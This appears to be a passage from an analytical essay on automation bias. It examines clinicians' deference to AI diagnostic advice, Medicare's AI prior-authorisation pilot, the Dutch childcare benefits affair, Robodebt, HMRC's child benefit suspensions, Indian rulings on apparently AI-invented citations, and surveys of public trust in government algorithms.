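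*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, so the evidence above doesn't prove that doctors defer to computers in particular. The Dutch school-board experiments had a similar result.

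### Mistakes the AI made by itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI system's own right and wrong answers instead of planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw the system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

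Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's advice. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The system's advice was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In total, there were 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, so physicians gave up their correct answer in 35% of them.

When physicians thought that no cited source supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Careful users ought to check the sources, but checking did not protect physicians who thought a source supported the wrong answer.

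These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been on harder questions. The 15 physicians who deferred to the AI in those cases may not all have shown automation bias either. A physician who changes her mind because a textbook passage appears to contradict her has weighed evidence, even if badly.

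Chanda and colleagues argue that their result differs from automation bias because physicians resisted wrong advice in most cases, whereas the bias would push resistance towards zero. That standard is too strict, because automation bias is a tendency and need not affect every decision. A physician who abandons a correct answer in a third of such cases can still harm many patients.

Other trials from 2026 report much lower rates, mostly because they use a different denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), reports a rate of 7%. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The 7% are cases in which a correct first estimate changed to a wrong one after inaccurate AI advice. Nobody made the second estimate without AI, so some of these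 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Wrong AI output turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 12 observations, a rate of only 0.2%. The pathologist's diagnosis matched a wrong AI output in 93 observations, but in 81 of these the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the harm almost eightfold.

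The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Calculated the same way, Chanda and colleagues' figure would be 2.3% (17 of 736) instead of 35%. A hospital needs the lower kind of figure to estimate how many patients the advice will harm, and the higher kind to judge whether its doctors would catch an error.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI, using a standard formula:

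weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. In the study's main statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own first estimate. That is not unreasonable in itself, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, but it is a problem when the image plainly contradicts the AI's estimate.

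### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience helps, but how much varies a lot between studies. The most alarming figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

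| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would therefore not find out how much their performance differs when the tool is wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the image. As in the Pakistan study, though, the comparison is with correct advice rather than with no advice, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing helpful advice.

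Other evidence is more reassuring about qualified doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 study in which explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and those with more clinical experience were more resistant to bad advice. More experienced participants also relied less on the AI in the pathology experiment.

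The task may explain part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to AI when its answer is hard to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong output. A general physician who knows a disease well can check a written argument against that knowledge, while a radiologist choosing between two neighbouring grades for a faint shadow has less to check the AI's answer against.

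The pathologists also relied more on the AI when the researchers limited their time, which is relevant to triage. Under time pressure, they did not overturn correct estimates more often, but when they did overturn one, their final estimate was further from the truth. Nurses in a crowded department have less time than pathologists and different skills, so a rate from either kind of study would be a poor estimate of the nurses' rate.

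### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

These rates may not be a reason to worry if the AI system is more accurate than the doctor. A doctor who defers more to such a system will make fewer mistakes overall, and efforts to make her more sceptical could harm patients.

The best-known evidence is a study that *Science* published in April 2026. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians, using the records of patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each suggested diagnoses at three stages, starting with triage. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing the source of each.

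The published version covers 76 patients. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50–55% for the two doctors. With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%. The model's triage lead over the better doctor is about nine patients, so its exact size is uncertain. But the model, o1, dates from 2024, and newer systems are much stronger. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes one that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

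Doctors often fail to get the full benefit of an AI that diagnoses better than they do. Brodeur and colleagues cite a trial with six difficult cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors using conventional resources scored 74%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together again did no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics reports that where AI outperforms people, adding a person to check its work has made the results worse. These are harms of algorithm aversion, and studies that supply only wrong advice can't detect them.

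Suppose an AI diagnoses 670 of 1,000 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 550 of them correctly. Both are right in 430 cases, only the AI is right in 240, only the doctor is right in 120, and both are wrong in 210. The doctor could ignore the AI, always follow it, or judge each disagreement herself. Suppose that when she judges, she accepts the AI's advice in 65% of the cases where only the AI is right and rejects it in 65% of the cases where only she is right. These rates are close to those that Chanda and colleagues found.

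| | Ignores the AI | Always follows it | Judges each disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own errors that the AI would have corrected | 240 | 0 | 84 |
| Right answers she gives up for a wrong one | 0 | 120 | 42 |
| Cases both get wrong | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Total errors | 450 | 330 | 336 |

Complete deference produces the fewest errors by a small margin, but it leaves all 330 of the AI's errors uncaught, including 120 that the doctor would have avoided alone. A doctor who uses her judgement catches 78 of those 120 but also rejects 84 pieces of good advice.

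In general, judging beats always following only when

(AI errors she catches) > (good AI advice she rejects).

This gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose a better system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor alone would be right in 30 of the other 100. There are 380 cases in which only the AI is right. Even if the doctor caught all 30 errors, she would cancel the benefit by rejecting the AI's advice in 8% of those 380 cases.

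The argument is right that a low rate of deference is not a sensible goal, but it does not show that automation bias is harmless. A doctor who always follows the AI, without opening the charts that contradict some of its answers, makes fewer errors than she would alone, but more than the 210 she would make if she judged every disagreement correctly.

Every error also counts equally in the total, although a missed stroke is worse than a missed sprain. A hospital that uses one AI system throughout may also give the same wrong answer to every patient of a certain kind, whereas two doctors will often make different mistakes.

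The model and the two physicians in the Boston comparison worked from text alone, so the result does not show that doctors have nothing to add. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that doctors also examine patients and hear the hesitation in their voices. A doctor who disagrees with the AI because of information it never received has a much better reason than one who disagrees after reading the same record. The study also tested diagnosis, whereas much of the work in an emergency department is deciding who needs treatment first and where to send patients.

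### Medicare's WISeR model

Governments also use AI to decide which care to pay for. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) on January 1, 2026. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now either get Medicare's approval before providing certain services, known as prior authorisation, or accept a review before Medicare pays. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

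Six private companies, one per state, use AI to check prior authorization requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The companies' systems issue the initial decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, but a licensed clinician must sign off before a company formally denies a request. Automation bias could therefore affect the clinician's decision to sign. For example, a clinician might approve a denial because the software found no record of earlier physiotherapy, even though the record is in the file.

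Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay is calculated from requests that, in the Government Accountability Office's words, "did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that the companies receive up to 25% of the savings, and that Medicare's own actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

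The penalty for poor work is small by comparison. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. At the top rate, a company could earn $500 by refusing a $2,000 procedure, or $450 after the largest cut.

The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months of the pilot, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. The agency that runs Medicare wrote to at least four of the six companies about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records also contain reports of harm to patients. According to a University of Washington table published by Senator Cantwell's office,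 approvals took 15–20 days, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before the pilot.

Critics blame automation bias for some of this. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports their argument that a clinician's signature is too weak a safeguard because busy clinicians often defer to AI. The denial figures don't establish whether the critics are right. A clinician might sign a wrong refusal because she trusts the software, because her employer earns money from refusals, or because the doctor's office left out a document. Delays are even weaker evidence of automation bias, since a reviewer who accepted every AI output without reading the file would be fast.

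In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and the rate rose to 84% after review. Of every 100 requests, 38 were initially refused and 22 of those were later approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* attributes the rise to review by a physician, which would mean that physicians in Texas did not simply confirm refusals. But some of the doctors asking for approval may have sent in missing documents after the first refusal, in which case the reviewer was responding to new information and not overriding the AI. The figures also don't show whether the 16 remaining refusals were correct.

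Appeals could help to answer that, but they are a skewed sample. Representative DelBene's office (2026) cites a 2018 inspector general's report that 75% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, were overturned. Patients with strong cases are presumably the most likely to appeal, so the rate among all denials is probably lower. In June 2026 the same office complained that Medicare had not released comprehensive data on WISeR.

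The best data so far measure how much care patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their finding that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also don't show how much of the fall came from refusals. Some doctors may have stopped offering a procedure to avoid the paperwork, in which case no reviewer, human or automated, would have seen those patients' cases.

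## Did automation bias cause the best-known tax and benefit failures?

Automation bias was probably at most a minor cause of the best-known tax and benefit failures, although investigators seldom collected the evidence needed to be sure. The three-part test requires that an official could have decided otherwise, had access to contrary information and followed the computer's output anyway. Investigators tend to ask who broke the law, who knew and how many people suffered, and they rarely reconstruct what an individual official saw on the screen and what else was in the file.

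### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefit, which covers between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare. Families on low incomes get the largest share. The administration pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some repayment is normal.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee, reports that the model scored each new or renewed application on how likely it was to be inaccurate. Part of the model learned from experience without a programmer changing it. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. People on low incomes also got higher scores from March 2016 at the latest, according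 to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

When an application scored high, the administration stopped paying the family and a civil servant reviewed the case by hand. The civil servant could not see which facts had produced the score.

Other accounts leave this reviewer out. Hadwick (2023), in *Error 404*, writes that the model could stop benefits and demand repayment without any human input. Homburg, in *The responsibility challenge for the digital age*, also says that no official assessed the cases afterwards. If they are right, there was no reviewer to show automation bias. Amnesty's account of a manual review is better supported, because it cites the data protection authority's investigation. The accounts may also describe different steps. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, but a civil servant decided whether to label the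 parents as fraudsters.

These reviewers therefore had some power to decide, but it is much less clear whether they followed wrong scores despite contrary information. Suppose a mother scored high because of her nationality and low income. A reviewer who didn't know this might assume that something suspicious in her paperwork had raised her score, and then treat a late payment as confirmation. Hiding the reasons for a score makes this mistake more likely, but nobody seems to have checked a sample of the files to see how often it happened.

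Some of the scores were correct. The model predicted inaccuracy, not fraud, and Homburg describes it as extremely accurate at flagging people who had made the tiniest mistakes. A reviewer who found a missing signature had confirmed the model's prediction, but if he then called the parent a fraudster, he did so without support from the model, which had not predicted fraud. Hadwick, however, cites a later government inquiry as showing that 94% of the model's predictions were wrong. Both claims could be true if the inquiry counted a prediction as correct only when there was fraud, while Homburg counts mistakes of any size. Neither claim shows how often reviewers accepted a wrong score.

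The repayment rules caused much of the financial damage. At the highest rate, a hypothetical family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year would receive €11,520 in benefit and pay €480 themselves. If they paid €100 too little, the tax administration could demand the whole €11,520 back. If a reviewer had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt of that size would automatically lead to a finding of intent or gross negligence, and they would lose the chance to repay in instalments. Even an attentive reviewer would have sent the same bill if he applied the repayment rule.

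The model did affect who received these bills. A low income raised both a family's score and its benefit, so the administration concentrated its checks on the families with the least money, who also had the most to repay. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

Management made things worse. The tax administration had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were correct. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, so they couldn't supply the evidence that might have changed a reviewer's mind. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, but the scandal became public only in 2018.

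Parents had to repay €35,000 on average and up to €250,000, according to Hadwick. Some lost their homes or their marriages, and the authorities took some children from their parents. Tens of thousands of families suffered, but the exact number is unknown. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. The number of compensated families is therefore a poor measure of how many families the state wronged, and an even poorer measure of how many errors the model caused.

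A second parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state in its 2024 report. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians demanded tougher enforcement, laws left officials little discretion, and courts upheld harsh outcomes. The main failures were therefore a bad rule and an unwillingness to listen to warnings. Individual officials' deference to the model may have added to these failures, but nobody has measured it.

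### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Where the two disagreed without explanation, the scheme could use income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, even though entitlement depended on income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13, when she has no income. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging gives

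(13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

To see the resulting debt, suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (The real rates were different.)

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | None | A$500 |
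| Benefit according to averaging | No claim to assess | A$100 |
| False debt per fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |

She now appears to owe A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error doesn't offset the overstatement.

The formula was reliable only for people with steady incomes, and few recipients had them. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and less than 3% of young people on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year.

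The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected less, wrongly recovering more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission.

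Most of these debts probably involved no official who could have been biased. Information Age reports that the government fully automated an existing procedure so that it could start as many debt reviews in a week as it usually did in a year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The commission also described the software as a set of extremely rigid business rules that allowed no departure from fixed actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

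Officials did take part at some points. Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, lists several versions of the scheme, including one called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. Staff doing this work by hand might have had a payslip that contradicted the average. If their instructions told them to use the average anyway, they had no power to decide otherwise, and their case fails the first part of the test. Staff who handled later disputes might also have upheld debts despite good evidence that the debts were wrong. That would be automation bias if they were free to cancel the debts, but nobody seems to have published a rate of automation bias for either group.

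More senior people had plenty of contrary information. In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned that the scheme might need a change in the law. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document on February 20 that mentioned this. The proposal later sent to the cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the royal commission found the proposal misleading. Tribunals then rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019.

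Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Robodebt, expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" had entered a government scheme. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called it remarkable that there had been so little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Robodebt was therefore a bad rule that the government automated without human review and then defended when people pointed out that it was wrong.

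### Child benefit and British travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK. In 2025 it used airline passenger records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for parents who had moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes in detail what followed.

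The records covered people who had planned to fly, including some who never did. HMRC wrongly suspected one family of emigrating after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The matching also left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland, so a mother who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin would seem never to have returned. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

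HMRC's pilot in 2024 allowed for this. Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the parent still had a job in the UK, and so they removed 527 of the 4,183 matches they investigated. HMRC suspended the other 3,656 claims and asked the parents for evidence. It found 61% of these claims ineligible, a higher rate than in its other child benefit checks. But 39% were eligible, so even in the pilot, suspending payments before asking any questions hurt many honest families.

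The experienced staff were not available in time for the full launch in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Staff agreed the change at a workshop. No senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risks. HMRC also searched five years of travel data, up from one year in the pilot, and noticed the difference only after the launch.

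By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. Parents suddenly lost income, and those who had travelled to other European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By April 2026 HMRC had found 38% of the claims ineligible and cleared 59%, or 14,156 families. It had not settled the rest. Some of the cleared families may have been ineligible, because HMRC had started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

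HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension manually, following guidance and taking account of other circumstances, such as a request for more time. The case could therefore in principle involve automation bias, but HMRC's account doesn't show how much freedom the temporary workers had. If they had to suspend every match that passed the remaining checks, they were carrying out the suspensions without deciding whether to make them.

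There is unusually good evidence that HMRC's own records contained signs of a UK job for thousands of the parents whose payments it had suspended. When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in late October, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22% of the total. But temporary workers had no training in how to look for those signs, so the information was hardly available to them.

Some matches come closer to passing the whole test. They concerned children born after the parent's supposed time abroad, so the absence could not have affected the claim. A worker could have seen this by comparing the dates. The National Audit Office doesn't report how many such claims there were or whether anyone compared the dates.

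Most public criticism has focused on the missing payroll check. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees HMRC, called dropping it a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. But the check could have prevented only a minority of the wrongful suspensions. At the pilot's rate it would have removed about 3,000 claims before suspension, and even the more generous version removed only 5,327 of the 14,156 that HMRC eventually cleared. The other eligible parents lost their payments because HMRC suspended claims before asking questions. Officials who followed that bad rule carefully would still have caused most of the harm.

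HMRC responded to warnings much faster than the Dutch and Australian governments had. Calls from parents rose in early October, and HMRC had stopped opening new cases by the end of the month. When it restarted in March 2026, it restored the initial payroll check and gave parents at least a month to reply before suspending anything.

### An Indian tax assessment and three non-existent judgments

In October 2025 the Bombay High Court cancelled a tax assessment because the official had ignored evidence and relied on court decisions that do not exist. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'* (2025) and a news agency report in ThePrint both state as fact that AI generated the decisions. The court's order, printed in full in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), does not state this as fact.

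The taxpayer, a company called KMG Wires, had declared an income of about 31 million rupees. The assessing officer raised this to 279 million by making two additions. For the larger one, of 227 million rupees, the officer counted loans from the company's directors as unexplained income, including money already outstanding at the start of the year. The officer cited three nonexistent decisions to justify including that money, and the company's lawyer argued that several real decisions supported the opposite conclusion.

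The judges seem to have suspected that the officer used AI, but they did not find that he or she had. They wrote that the tax authority had to show where the decisions came from. They then remarked generally that people in the era of AI tend to rely heavily on its results, and that officials with judicial functions must verify these results before using them, or "mistakes like the present one creep in". The order does not include the name of a tool or an admission that the officer used one. The tax authority's lawyer simply called the citations an error.

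The suspicion is reasonable, because language models are known to invent plausible citations. The officer could also have copied the references from a colleague or an unreliable website. If AI did supply them, the case would meet the three-part test quite well, because the officer had the power to decide and could have looked up the decisions, but used them anyway.

The smaller addition, of about 22 million rupees, is better documented and can be explained without AI. The officer disallowed some purchases mainly because the supplier had not replied to a notice. The supplier had replied on March 8, 2025, 19 days before the officer issued the assessment, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and other documents. The tax authority later apologised for overlooking the reply. The notice had asked for an answer by March 5, so the officer may have recorded that there was no reply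 when the deadline passed and never checked again. An officer this careless with documents might have been just as careless with citations from any source.

A later ruling, the Supreme Court of India's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), offers firmer evidence about AI. The case concerned a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The judges looked up the decisions that the customs official had cited. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others were real but did not support the points he cited them for. The judges concluded that the official had relied on AI hallucinations, cancelled the penalty and ordered a different official to decide the case again.

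Of all these cases, this one most resembles individual automation bias, though the evidence is incomplete. The judges inferred the use of AI from the citations, and the government's lawyer did not contest this, but they did not establish which tool the official used or what he believed about it. The Gujarat High Court had upheld the penalty in January 2026, when the order already contained the false references. Human review evidently doesn't help much if the reviewer skips the same checks.

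People other than tax officials also make such mistakes. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) opened a judgment about a tribunal by noting that this was "yet again a case" of reliance on material invented by AI.

### Can an institution have automation bias?

The table applies the test to the individual officials in each case.

| Case | Could the official decide otherwise? | Did the official have contrary information? | Did the official follow a wrong automated output? | Main failure |
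|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, at least about the fraud label | Probably in some cases | Not measured | Harsh repayment rules and ignored warnings |
| Robodebt | Usually no official decided | Usually not applicable | Usually not applicable | A bad rule, no human review and ignored warnings |
| UK child benefit | Unclear | In some files | Yes, though perhaps only by following instructions | Suspending before asking, and moving a human check |
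| KMG Wires | Yes | Yes | Not established, because the source is unknown | An individual official's failure to check |
| Indian customs penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the Supreme Court | Individual deference to AI |

One reply is that the test should be applied to the institution rather than its junior staff. On this view, an institution shows automation bias, even if none of its junior staff do, when it receives information that a system's output is wrong and has the power to stop using the system but carries on. Robodebt seems to fit, because tribunals kept rejecting averaged debts while the government kept issuing them. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, comes close to this view when she blames the failure on people's poor judgement about what the machine could do.

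The argument has some force. If the definition covers only officials who might have questioned an output, a department whose leaders removed all of those officials would have no automation bias. That would be an odd conclusion about a department that relies on computers completely.

The objection is that this stretches the term too far to explain anything. Automation bias is a mistake about evidence, but a government may keep using a bad formula for other reasons, such as saving money or looking tough on fraud. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) cites the royal commission's description of a political culture in which Morrison appeared as a "welfare cop". Ministers who wanted to look tough on fraud could like the software's results without overrating the software.

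The history of averaging also supports the objection. BTW Media notes that averaging did not originate with an algorithm, and that earlier compliance work had also compared reported income with tax data. Robodebt differed in its scale and in the expectation that recipients would find their old pay records. If ministers would also have dismissed warnings about the same debts had clerks produced them with calculators, their behaviour had little to do with trust in computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could make this kind of comparison, between an algorithm and consultants, but no one can rerun Robodebt with clerks. Still, the evidence about ministers' motives suggests that they would have responded the same way to debts calculated by hand.

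The objection is weakest in the UK case. HMRC had good reason to trust the pilot's results, but these came from travel data combined with a check by experienced staff. HMRC then removed that check from the start of the process and still suspended payments immediately, as if the data alone were as reliable. That looks like over-reliance by an organisation, and it contradicted what the Home Office had said about the data.

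But HMRC moved the check because it lacked suitable staff, and its internal auditors found that nobody had properly considered the risk. They did not report that managers thought the check unnecessary. To show institutional automation bias, an investigator would need evidence such as minutes showing that managers argued at the workshop that the data were good enough without the check. Without such evidence, ordinary bad management explains the decision just as well.

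The narrower meaning is therefore more useful, partly because the label affects the choice of remedy. If Robodebt counts as automation bias, the obvious remedy is to have officials approve every debt notice and train them to be sceptical. But even a sceptical official who had to apply income averaging would still have sent the woman in the example a bill for A$5,200.

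## Do citizens trust government algorithms too much?

Most surveys find that citizens are cautious about government algorithms, which gives little reason to think they trust them too much. But surveys measure opinions, and someone with a low opinion of an algorithm may still accept its wrong output without checking. There is much less evidence about this behaviour.

### Trust, approval and reliance

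Trust in an institution, approval of automation and reliance on a particular output don't always go together. A pensioner might distrust the government and dislike computers making decisions, yet every spring confirm the tax return her tax office has filled in for her without reading it. Her neighbour might trust the tax office and be glad that software does the work, but check every figure against his own papers. In a survey he would appear more trusting than she does, but she is the one who would miss a mistake in the return.

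Automation bias requires reliance on a particular output. The pensioner accepted the figure even though she could have corrected it and had a pension statement that contradicted it. She therefore meets the same three-part test as an official who follows a wrong flag.

Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects a good result. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which depends on an agency's ability, benevolence and integrity. Even very high trust isn't excessive if the agency deserves it, and a trust score doesn't measure whether it does.

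Research in Estonia suggests that trust in technology differs from trust in government. In the survey experiments in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, people who trusted technology and found chatbots useful were more willing to use them to deal with the state, but trust in government made no detectable difference. The experiments measured intentions, since nobody had to act on a chatbot's answer.

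### What the Estonian survey measured

In mid-2024 the Foresight Centre, a think tank at Estonia's parliament, published a report on whether Estonians were ready for automated decisions in public services. According to AM's *Raport* (2024), a news account of the findings, Estonians were more positive about such decisions than Swedes and Germans, and half expected them to save time and money. Tea Danilov, who heads the centre, attributed this to general trust in technology and the digital state. She called it support given in advance, which the state still has to earn.

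The figures probably come from a survey that *Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) describes in more detail, since the countries and measures match. If so, people answered in October and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The polling company surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, all aged 18 to 75. Only 15–17% of the people it contacted took part, which is normal for an online panel, but the rest may have had different views.

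Respondents rated how well automation suited several settings, such as health care and municipal administration, and gave their views on three hypothetical cases. In the first, software sorted jobseekers into groups that received different kinds of support. In the second, software predicted whether a child would come to harm at home, and a high score triggered a visit from social workers. In the third, police stopped and searched anyone a facial recognition system matched to its database, even though the system had a rather high false positive rate.

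| Average rating (higher is more positive) | Scale | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation in public administration | 1–5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sorting jobseekers | 1–4 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicting harm to children | 1–4 | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 1–4 | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Estonia's score of 2.5 for automation in general is the highest of the three countries, but it is still below 3, the middle of the scale. Estonians were the least positive about using automation to sort jobseekers, and the differences between countries were small in all three hypothetical cases.

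AM also reports that nearly 30% of Estonians were well aware of their data rights and distrusted state institutions, and that about a third couldn't or wouldn't choose. With the half who expected savings, these figures add up to more than 100%, so the groups must overlap or come from different samples.

The average awareness score in Estonia was 1.6, on a scale that AM gives as 1 to 5 and Kaun and colleagues give as 1 to 3. The score is low on either scale, but the questions were about people's rights over their data. They didn't measure how well people understood the systems or whether they would notice a wrong output.

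Surprisingly, people in the survey who had more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to be less positive about the three cases. But a later survey in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that people who trusted their government were generally more optimistic about its use of AI. The results may differ because Kaun and colleagues compared people who gave automation similar ratings for suitability. If trust raises those ratings, their comparison removes that part of the effect of trust.

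Estonians appear much less enthusiastic in the 2025 OECD survey. Respondents said how confident they were that government AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs, fair treatment and human control of critical decisions. On average across the OECD, 35% weren't confident of any of them. Estonia was among the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence. The questions differed from those used in 2021, so the results don't prove that opinion has worsened since then.

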